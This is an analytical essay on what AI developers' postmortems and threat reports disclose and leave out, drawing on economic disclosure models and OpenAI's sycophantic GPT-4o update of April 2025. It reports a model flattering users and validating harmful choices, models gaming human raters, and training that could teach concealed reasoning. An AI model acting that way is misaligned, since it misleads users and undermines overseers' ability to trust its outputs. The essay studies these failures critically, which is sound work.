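# What AI developers' postmortems and threat reports reveal and leave out

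## What do AI developers publish when something goes wrong?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), publish accounts of some of the things that go wrong with those models. Most of these accounts are either postmortems or threat intelligence reports. A *postmortem* explains what happened in a failure, why it happened, whom it affected and what will change. A *threat intelligence report*, or threat report, describes people or groups whom a developer caught misusing its models. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain serious incidents to officials, but the companies mostly write these accounts voluntarily and decide what to include.

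OpenAI has written both postmortems and threat reports. In a 2025 postmortem, it explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, too flattering. Its threat reports go back to February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the company presents them as case studies that should help its industry and "wider society" identify and avoid such threats.

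The two kinds of document deal with two kinds of problem. *Misuse* is the use of a model by an outside person for a harmful purpose that the developer forbids. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an ordinary case, in which scammers had ChatGPT write messages that might be more engaging, and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker, than the usual scam text. An *own-system failure* is harm or a near miss that comes from the developer's own model, training, testing or infrastructure, with no malicious user involved. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its training process had accidentally graded the written-out reasoning of some released models, which the company tries to avoid because it can teach a model to produce reasoning that conceals what the model is doing. The two categories can overlap. When a scammer gets past a filter that should have stopped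 him, the company can present the incident as misuse or as a failure of its filter.

*Selective disclosure* means publishing information after choosing the cases, the facts, the timing or the audience. The term does not imply bad faith, and practically every postmortem and threat report fits it. For example, OpenAI's threat report of 8 October 2026 describes two covert influence operations in some detail but does not give the number of accounts involved or identify the people ultimately behind them.

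### Four choices

The October report is worth following a little further, because all four of the discloser's choices are visible in it.

OpenAI chose to write up two operations, one of Russian origin and one of Iranian origin. Readers cannot tell from this how many others it found in the same months. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024, but that total excludes any it disrupted and did not report.

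OpenAI chose which facts to include. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it named the front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and said that the local staff apparently had no idea whom they were working for. It also disclosed that the Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines, and it rated the severity of the Russian operation five on a scale of six. It left out the number of accounts and who ultimately ran the operations. There may be good reasons for that (a company may not know who is paying), but although outsiders can judge how elaborate the Russian operation was, they can't tell how much it used ChatGPT.

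OpenAI chose when to publish. The first of the Iranian articles appeared in July 2025, and the public heard about the operation about fifteen months later. That gap includes the time OpenAI needed to catch the accounts and any time it then decided to wait.

OpenAI also chose who would receive the information. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI said it had shared information about both operations with the relevant authorities. Officials may therefore know a good deal that the public does not. Companies also share information with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had "successfully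 shared" such information. It did not say which firms had done so or what sort of incident they had shared, so the public has so far learned only that the sharing takes place.

### Where the bad news appears

Developers describe problems most fully in postmortems and threat reports, but they also report bad news in system cards, enforcement statistics and statements to the press. A *system card* is published with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. *Enforcement statistics* are running counts of things like banned accounts.

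| Document | Who writes it | How often | Does anyone outside check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmortem | The company's technical and safety staff | After a failure the company decides to explain | Not as a rule |
| Threat report | The company's investigators | Every two to four months at OpenAI of late; less regularly elsewhere | Not as a rule, though authorities or other firms may receive the underlying data |
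| System card | The teams that built and tested the model | With each major model | In part: outside testers contribute to some, but the company controls the text |
| Enforcement statistics | The company's trust and safety staff | Periodically | Not as a rule |
| Statement to the press | Executives or press officers | When a story breaks or a reporter asks | Sometimes, by the reporter |

The pace in the threat-report row is OpenAI's. It published reports in February, June and October 2025 and again in February 2026. It has since published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June 2026 and another report in October. It also published a case about a Russian network with a fake "sovereignty" index, which Paganini (2026) covered in August in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The earlier reports were collections, while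 the recent ones each cover a single topic or a pair of related operations.

System cards come closest to having an outside check, but the check is limited. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed AI companies about outside testing for its twice-yearly grading of them, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has the final say over what its system cards contain, and Google DeepMind said the same of its equivalent, the model card. OpenAI added that some testers publish separately after it has reviewed their text. It gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which stated that OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI also said that some government testers themselves prefer to keep their full findings private.

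Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. Its model card did not mention them, and the company disclosed them only in reply to a direct question from outside. Nothing suggests that the changes mattered.

Enforcement statistics give totals but almost no detail about individual cases, which is the reverse of what threat reports give. Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it has banned, the appeals it has processed, the reports of child sexual abuse material it has sent to the US clearing house for such reports, and the requests it has received from law enforcement.

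### Two borrowed traditions

AI developers took their two main documents, the postmortem and the threat report, from other industries. The postmortem comes from companies that run websites and cloud services. After an outage, engineers reconstruct the timeline, look for the cause, work out which customers lost service and list the repairs. By custom, they look for a weak process rather than a person to blame. The threat report comes from commercial cybersecurity. Security firms study a hacking group, give it a nickname, describe its methods and list the technical traces it leaves, so that other defenders can search their own networks for them. A good report also advertises the firm. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that publications by OpenAI and Anthropic echo "classic threat intel sharing" and also let the companies show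 policymakers that they can regulate themselves.

Readers have to rely more on the author's word in AI developers' postmortems and threat reports than in the cloud and security reports they are modeled on. Customers notice when a cloud service goes down, so the provider can choose what to explain but can hardly deny the outage. A subtle fault in a model's training, however, may be invisible to everyone outside the company. Similarly, several security firms often track the same hackers and can compare findings, but the conversations in which a scammer used ChatGPT are stored on OpenAI's servers.

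Postmortems and threat reports also differ from incident reporting systems like those in aviation or medicine. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a system in which companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident can report it to an institution responsible for the products or their oversight. The institution can then use the reports to prevent repeats, spot new risks, judge whether safety measures work or help insurers estimate risk. In a postmortem or threat report, only the company reports. That is one argument for legal reporting duties, which LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, defends as a way to learn of serious events that companies "might otherwise be reluctant to disclose".

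### Who publishes

The most detailed comparison of companies is the one in the *AI Safety Index*, whose latest edition appeared in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June. One of its 37 indicators, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", covers what each of nine companies has promised to report and what it has in fact reported, to governments, to other companies or to the public. The kinds of incident it has in view include large-scale misuse, near misses and scheming by AI models. The entries come to roughly this:

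| Company | Public accounts listed | Commitment to notify governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threat reports of March, August and November 2025; enforcement statistics | Procedures for classifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Nine threat reports, February 2024 to February 2026 | "No policy" |
| Google DeepMind | One threat report, January 2025 | "Aims" to share information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
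| Meta | None; promises to update a model's preparedness report after a major incident | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | None | None found |
| Mistral | None | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None | No company commitment listed; Chinese rules require reports to the authorities |

OpenAI's "no policy" entry answers a narrower question than whether the company reports incidents. The institute had asked whether a company must notify outside authorities when *testing* shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. A company could truthfully answer no and still have procedures for reporting an actual incident, so this entry is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic's entry describes a document that sets out how the company complies with California's law and the EU's AI Act,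 so the document is not purely a voluntary commitment. The count of nine reports for OpenAI is probably too high, because the entries for May and August 2024 have the same title and link to the same page.

The institute's list has a more serious gap. The institute's definition includes near misses and misbehaving models, but every dated publication it lists for this indicator is a threat report about other people's misconduct. Readers can therefore learn little from the incident-reporting entries about how candid a company is about its own failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o episode appears elsewhere in the index, in the company's answer to a survey question about emergency response. A separate indicator records major safety incidents and how companies handled them, but it covers only incidents that were already public.

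Incident reporting doesn't get its own grade either. It is one of ten indicators in a domain called Information Sharing, and seven outside experts grade each domain as a whole, weighting the indicators as they see fit. Anthropic got a B+ in this domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. The domain also covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the B+ shouldn't be read as a grade for admitting mistakes. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

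Developers' commitments on incident reporting seem to be changing faster than what they publish. In the previous edition, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By mid-2026 Anthropic had one, written to satisfy legislation, and Meta had made some written commitments. The only additions to the public record were one threat report from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

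*AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank on national security, gives a wider but much cruder count. It reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and counted those that tell the public in some detail about novel risks connected with what they sell or the people who use it. Of the American firms, 60% met this test, and none of the Chinese ones did.

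This criterion is loose. A threat report seems to satisfy it, and a good system card might too. A firm with one detailed page would count the same as a firm with a dozen reports. With at most thirty firms counted, reclassifying three American ones would move the 60% by ten points or more. The think tank also has a stake in the result. It published the review under a project that exists to argue that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race, and a finding that American firms are more transparent helps that argument.

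The contrast is probably still real, since the Future of Life Institute, which has no such aim, also lists no public incident reports from the three Chinese companies it covers. Whether the count is exactly zero depends on the definition. The institute credits Alibaba Cloud with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers", which sounds like at least some information on a novel risk. Both comparisons also look mostly at what the public can read. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require generative AI providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities. These rules are more about controlling information than about catastrophic risk, but a firm that followed them fully and published nothing would still count as a zero in the think tank's review.

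## Why would a company disclose bad news, and what would it keep back?

Six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison publish no incident reports, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have withheld most of what they disclosed. Economists have been asking since about 1980 why a firm would volunteer information that makes it look bad. They were thinking of salesmen and stock-market investors, so their answers apply only partly to AI developers, but those answers describe fairly precisely which bad news a self-interested company would release and which it would withhold.

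### When silence gives the firm away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing can conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. A buyer who hears "at least six" can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he gives the true number.

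Economists call this result *unravelling*. Suppose a company's private news is scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), with every score equally likely. Outsiders who hear the news value the company at that score. If they hear nothing, they value it at the average score of the companies that stay silent. If every company stayed silent, that average would be 0.5, and any company with a score above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Once those companies disclose, the average for the silent ones falls to 0.25, so companies between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose as well. The average then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a company with the worst possible news has no reason to disclose.

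Laws that make companies report their failures would be unnecessary if this result always held, but it rests on strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that the seller tells the truth, that buyers can check his statement afterwards at no cost, and that they know he has the information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and explicitly required that the buyer also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

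Milgrom also worked out what happens when the buyer can take in only a few facts. If the salesman has ten and the buyer can absorb three, the salesman reports the three most favourable. The buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst he has heard, so he isn't fooled, but he never learns what they are. A threat report that describes a few cases out of an unknown number is closer to this situation than to the box of apples.

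### Two reasons to stay quiet

Firms do keep bad news to themselves, and economists explained why by relaxing one assumption at a time. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, for students at Stanford, sets out a general version of Verrecchia's model, and the example with v follows from it.

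Suppose that disclosure costs the company c, so that a company that discloses ends up with v − c. Suppose also that companies stay silent whenever v is below some threshold t. The silent companies then lie evenly between 0 and t, and outsiders value them at the average, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

When c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so companies hide the worst 20% of news. A company at 0.15, for example, would end up at 0.05 if it disclosed, whereas outsiders value a silent company at 0.1. It therefore stays silent, even though everyone knows that its news is bad and roughly how bad. At c = 0.5, no company discloses anything.

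Smith concludes from this model that disclosure does not raise a company's valuation on average, because whatever the company gains by disclosing good news, it loses when it stays silent. But disclosure still has a cost. Averaged over all the news it might have, the company in the example ends up with 0.42, when it could have had 0.5 by binding itself never to disclose. The company would therefore see disclosure as a waste. Outsiders might disagree, particularly if the "cost" is that competitors learn something useful.

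Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Managers can't be withholding it to protect the business. One explanation, as Smith presents it, is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

To put numbers on this, make disclosure free again and let p be the probability that the company is informed. An uninformed company is silent because it has nothing to say. This happens with probability 1 − p, and the average v for such a company is 0.5. An informed company is silent if its news is below t. This happens with probability p·t, and the average is t/2. Outsiders can't tell these companies apart, so they value any silent company at the weighted average,

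[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t].

A company at the threshold gets t if it discloses and this average if it doesn't. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). For three values of p:

| Chance that the company is informed (p) | It hides news below (t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
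|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

The surer outsiders are that a company would know about its own problems, the less it can hide, and the more suspicious they should be when it says nothing. This suspicion also hurts companies that have found nothing. Such a company should be valued at 0.5, but outsiders value it at 0.41 when p is 0.5 and at 0.24 when p is 0.9. It therefore has a selfish reason to let an outsider confirm that it has nothing to report.

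In both models, companies disclose some bad news. With p = 0.9, an informed company discloses even worse-than-average news, between 0.24 and 0.5, because silence would look worse. It withholds only news below 0.24. If disclosure also costs 0.1, that threshold rises to about 0.35.

### Applying this to AI incidents

Outsiders can check a visible failure, such as GPT-4o's flattery, much better than a fault in training. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, assumed that managers can make verifiable announcements, and noted in support that they learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can inspect a budget, and can also inspect a developer's training records and chat logs, but the public sees only the company's account of those records and logs. No reader can check that a developer has reported everything it knows, so Milgrom's condition about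 completeness fails for practically every company.

The public also doesn't know how closely each developer watches for trouble. xAI and Mistral publish no threat reports, and the natural conclusion is that we can't tell how hard either company looks. This is Dye's situation with a low p. Under pure unravelling, readers should instead conclude that both have had the worst incidents imaginable, which would be silly. A developer that does publish threat reports shows that it employs investigators who catch scammers and propagandists, so a later silence about scammers is harder to attribute to ignorance.

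One company's disclosure can also put pressure on others. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. It also describes how waste-management firms followed Chambers Development in writing off the costs of their disposal arrangements. AI developers train and test their systems in broadly similar ways, so once one admits to a particular training fault, reporters and researchers can ask the rest whether they have looked for it.

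Disclosure can also hurt the company. A postmortem may show rivals how it trains and tests its models. It may also help a plaintiff, especially if it says who knew what and when. A threat report that explains how the company caught a scammer also shows the next scammer what to avoid. In the basic model, disclosure costs the company the same amount whatever the news is. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies a setting in which disclosure costs more when the company knows more that outsiders don't. That seems closer to the AI case, because the detail outside researchers most lack, the exact wording that got a user past a safeguard, is also the one other attackers would most like to have.

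The harm that disclosure can do therefore affects which facts a company puts into a report as well as which incidents it reports at all. A developer would probably say that an attack took place but leave out how it got through. Avoiding helping attackers is a good reason to withhold a detail, but a company can give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing one, and a reader who hasn't seen the detail can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

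Companies are probably also less likely to disclose a failure when they are unsure what happened. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) restates Verrecchia's 1990 result that, when disclosure has a fixed cost, companies with more precise information withhold less, because withholding it hurts them more. By that logic, a company that has traced a failure to its cause is more likely to write it up than one that has seen a model do something strange and can't explain it. That would be a pity, because outside help may do the most good when a near miss is unexplained.

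### Other motives for disclosure

Smith says that managers often disclose bad news. He cites 2020 work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which fitted voluntary disclosure models to data and found that they could not explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. In the standard model, the manager cares only about the short-term share price, but AI companies have at least four other reasons to disclose bad news.

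A company may disclose bad news to warn others. OpenAI gives this as the purpose of its threat reports, which makes sense because a scammer banned from ChatGPT can open an account with a competitor the same day. But a company with this motive could warn other firms privately, and it would want to include details that defenders can use. A report that tells a vivid story without those details is less useful as a warning.

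A company may also expect the story to come out anyway and prefer to tell it first. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a manager who decides whether to disclose without knowing what outside news, true or false, is about to reach the public. In the model, no rule of disclosing everything better than a fixed cutoff is an equilibrium. That makes an AI developer's silence harder to interpret, since the company may be gambling that no reporter has the story.

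Companies that delay disclosure risk appearing to have withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to the case in which investors learn the bad news for themselves. If managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as people feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. This inference is weaker for AI incidents, because a developer may have started investigating only when the story broke. If a postmortem accurately records when staff first noticed the problem, readers can tell whether the company was slow or secretive.

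Smith also mentions that managers who disclose bad news may gain a reputation for being forthcoming, which may make people readier to believe them later. AI companies badly need this trust because outsiders can't check much of what they say about safety. But a company can earn it by admitting minor faults and then rely on it when leaving out a major one, so candour about minor faults is only modest evidence of candour about major ones.

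The fourth motive is to influence regulation. As Forrester observed, threat reports let developers show policymakers that they can regulate themselves. A company that wants stricter rules, for its rivals or for everyone, could also publish alarming cases to argue for them. Whether companies choose cases this way is an empirical question. Existing law adds to the pressure to disclose if a company fears that a court will punish it for withholding bad news, and Smith lists that fear among the reasons managers disclose it.

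In May 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally graded some models' written-out reasoning, which outsiders would probably never have noticed. In Dye's model, a company discloses news in such a case only if it is better than what people would otherwise assume. That may explain the admission, but a wish to warn other developers or to look candid would explain it just as well.

### Where the models fit badly

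The single scale from 0 to 1 suits some incidents better than others. Everyone would agree that a serious training fault is worse news than a trivial one, but readers may disagree about where to place "we caught government hackers using our model." One will take it as proof that the company is vigilant, another as proof that its product is dangerous, and a third may be impressed that the hackers found the product worth using. The unravelling argument requires outsiders to agree on which news is worse, so it applies better to failures of a company's own systems than to misuse.

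Grossman's buyers are also far more suspicious than most real readers. Few people who use a chatbot wonder what its maker hasn't published. If only specialists take silence as a sign of bad news, companies lose little by staying silent and will hide more than the thresholds above suggest. Those thresholds are only illustrations, since it is hard to see how anyone would measure c or p for an actual AI company.

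In the standard models, disclosure is also a single choice about a settled fact. But a developer may learn over weeks that an anomaly that seemed small was large, and it can publish early, publish late or wait for the investigation to finish. All of these count as disclosure, although a warning that comes a year late may be useless to the people it concerned.

My biggest worry would be the fixed p.

 

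In these examples, outsiders treat the company's chance of being informed as fixed, but a developer decides how much to spend on monitoring, how many odd results to investigate and how long to keep its logs. A developer that fears what it might find can look less hard and then truthfully say that it knows of no serious incidents. Outsiders could judge it more harshly if they could see how little it looked, but monitoring is mostly as hard for them to see as the incidents are.

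## What did OpenAI explain about the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

ChatGPT's users noticed what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025 almost at once and posted the evidence online, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it. The company published a short explanation within days and a much longer one on 2 May. Readers can compare both with what some staff remember in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

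*Sycophancy* in an AI model means putting the user's approval ahead of a truthful or useful answer. A sycophantic chatbot praises bad ideas and agrees with mistaken beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode adds that such a model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers, making the answers look better without improving them.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but users soon disagreed. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT reassured people who told it that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. It also told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

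Altman acknowledged the problem before the weekend ended. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* reports that he promised fixes and said OpenAI would share what it learned. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April it started to restore an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

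OpenAI's short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed within about a day. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said little about how that had happened.

### How the training went wrong

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's long post, explains the training process behind the update. To make an update, engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

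The score combines several *reward signals*. Different signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of "memory", which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. Memory also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence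 of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If one change makes ratings 20% of the total score, the honest answer still scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. The same is true of a second change, tested separately, that also moves 20% of the weight towards what users like. With both changes, ratings make up 40% of the total and the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4. The two answers tie when ratings make up 37.5%. OpenAI published no figures of this kind, so outsiders can't tell how close its earlier updates came to that point.

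### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI checks an update in several ways before launch. *Offline evaluations* test the model on prepared sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch, but in April 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and direct harm. OpenAI also tested for misbehaviour such as deception, but mainly to track progress. It also runs a small *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

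Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it, and so no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions, a decision it called "the wrong call" in the long post.

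The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. People often like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a test of what people like. OpenAI had used users' approval to train the model and then to judge whether the training had worked. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely.

### What the second post added

| | First post | Post of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
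| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | An ordinary part of shaping the model | An additional signal that arrived with this update |
| Timeline | "Last week's" update, since withdrawn | Day by day, from 24 to 28 April |
| Tests before launch | None mentioned | Each kind of test, with results in words only |
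| Internal warnings | None mentioned | Some expert testers thought the behaviour slightly off |
| Decision to launch | None mentioned | "The wrong call" |
| Possible harm | Discomfort and distress | Also fuelled anger, impulsive acts, emotional over-reliance and mental health |
| Scale | 500 million people use ChatGPT each week | No figure |
| Remedies | Changes to training, more tests, more control for users | Changes to how OpenAI tests, approves and announces updates |

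The second post is more detailed on almost every point, but it omits the only number in the first that gave any idea of scale. The posts are also hard to reconcile on user ratings. In the first, OpenAI said it uses the thumbs buttons when shaping a model's behaviour, but in the second it called them a new signal. It may previously have used the ratings less directly. In any case, users' preferences already mattered a good deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes researchers showing users millions of pairs of answers and training updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

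In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything at all. He was delighted with the second post, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

Before OpenAI published its first post, Altman had already promised to share the lessons, and the company probably needed a few more days to work out what had happened. The second post was therefore not necessarily a response to criticism, though criticism may have affected how much OpenAI decided to tell. In that post, OpenAI said only that it wanted to explain why it had missed the problem, what it had learned and what it would improve.

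### Which promises can outsiders confirm?

| Promise | What outsiders can tell |
|---|---|
| Let users choose among several default personalities (first post) | OpenAI kept it. By November 2025 the choices included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Partly confirmed. The Times reported that such tests were already in development and that OpenAI saw an urgent need to speed them up |
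| Let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Very little, unless OpenAI cancels a launch for this reason and says so |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing by staff | Very little, since this happens inside the company |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with users "in some cases" | Users could confirm that one took place, but "some cases" makes the promise hard to break |
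| Improve offline and A/B tests, and check better whether models follow the Model Spec | Only what OpenAI publishes about its tests |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Readers can inspect the release notes, but only OpenAI knows about any update it leaves out |

The promises that would have mattered most in April are the hardest to check. Some of OpenAI's testers already thought something was wrong, and the company promised to listen to them next time. To check that promise, an outsider would need to know what the testers said about a later update and what the company then did.

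A sycophancy test might not be enough either. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had one, but asked what it would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, since research suggested that fully addressing sycophancy would take larger changes to how developers build and train models.

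Later models give some indirect evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested GPT-5 with psychiatrists at Stanford and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These results suggest that the product improved, but they don't show whether a worried tester can now stop a launch.

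The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Gaps a reader could see in May 2025

A careful reader could have noticed on the day the long post came out that it left out several facts. OpenAI didn't explain why it omitted them, so the reasons suggested here are inferences.

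OpenAI gave no test scores. It said that the offline evaluations "generally looked good", but not by how much the new version beat the old one, how many people took part in the A/B test or how many expert testers had doubts. OpenAI must have had most of these figures, and it probably withheld them for commercial reasons, perhaps also fearing that plaintiffs would use them. It had no sycophancy score to publish because it had no test for sycophancy.

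OpenAI also did not disclose how it weighted the reward signals. The most likely reason is again commercial secrecy, since the weights are part of how it trains its models and competitors would like to have them. Security seems a weak explanation, because a scammer would gain very little from learning how much a thumbs-up counted in training.

OpenAI didn't say how many people had used the faulty version. The 500 million in its first post was ChatGPT's weekly audience, and some of those people would have used another model or not used ChatGPT that weekend. OpenAI could presumably have counted or at least estimated the users of that version, so liability or embarrassment is a better explanation for the omission than missing data.

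Missing data explains much of OpenAI's silence about harm. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking at the time for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and OpenAI published estimates of such signs only later. OpenAI couldn't report a number it had never tried to collect, a monitoring problem that the disclosure models leave out. The Times doesn't suggest that the company avoided looking because it feared what it might find.

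The posts also contain no example of a sycophantic answer, so readers had to find examples on Reddit. Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations. In a statement about a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI (2025) said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and had given the court the chat transcripts under seal. But staff could have written their own prompt, such as a bad business idea, and published the reply. Liability or public relations may partly explain why OpenAI described the flattery without showing it.

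Finally, OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch" without naming the people who decided. The custom of not blaming individuals in postmortems is enough to explain this, though concern about legal liability would also be a reason to omit names. The Times reported that Turley was overseeing the update, but not who made the final decision.

### What employees described in November

The Times also reported things that readers of the long post could not have known were missing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries relied partly on anonymous sources, and some details come from only three or four employees. But others spoke with the company's approval, and much of what they described agrees with OpenAI's own account.

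OpenAI had narrowed many candidates for the update to a handful, and the winner, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's long post listed "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests generally measure, but it explained the launch by saying that users liked the model. That explanation suggests that the company misread feedback about quality, whereas the employees' account suggests that it may also have been choosing the model that was better for growth. HH did well on both measures, so an outsider can't tell which one decided the choice.

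The accounts differ more directly about the warnings. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. Its responses did too much to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

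These accounts may not quite contradict each other. OpenAI admitted that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and they may have done so in the channel, outside the formal tests. Even so, "slightly off" is a mild summary of what the employees described. Concern about liability would explain the mild wording, because launching after a specific warning looks worse than launching after a vague one. That is an inference, though, and whoever wrote the post may simply have known less than the testers did.

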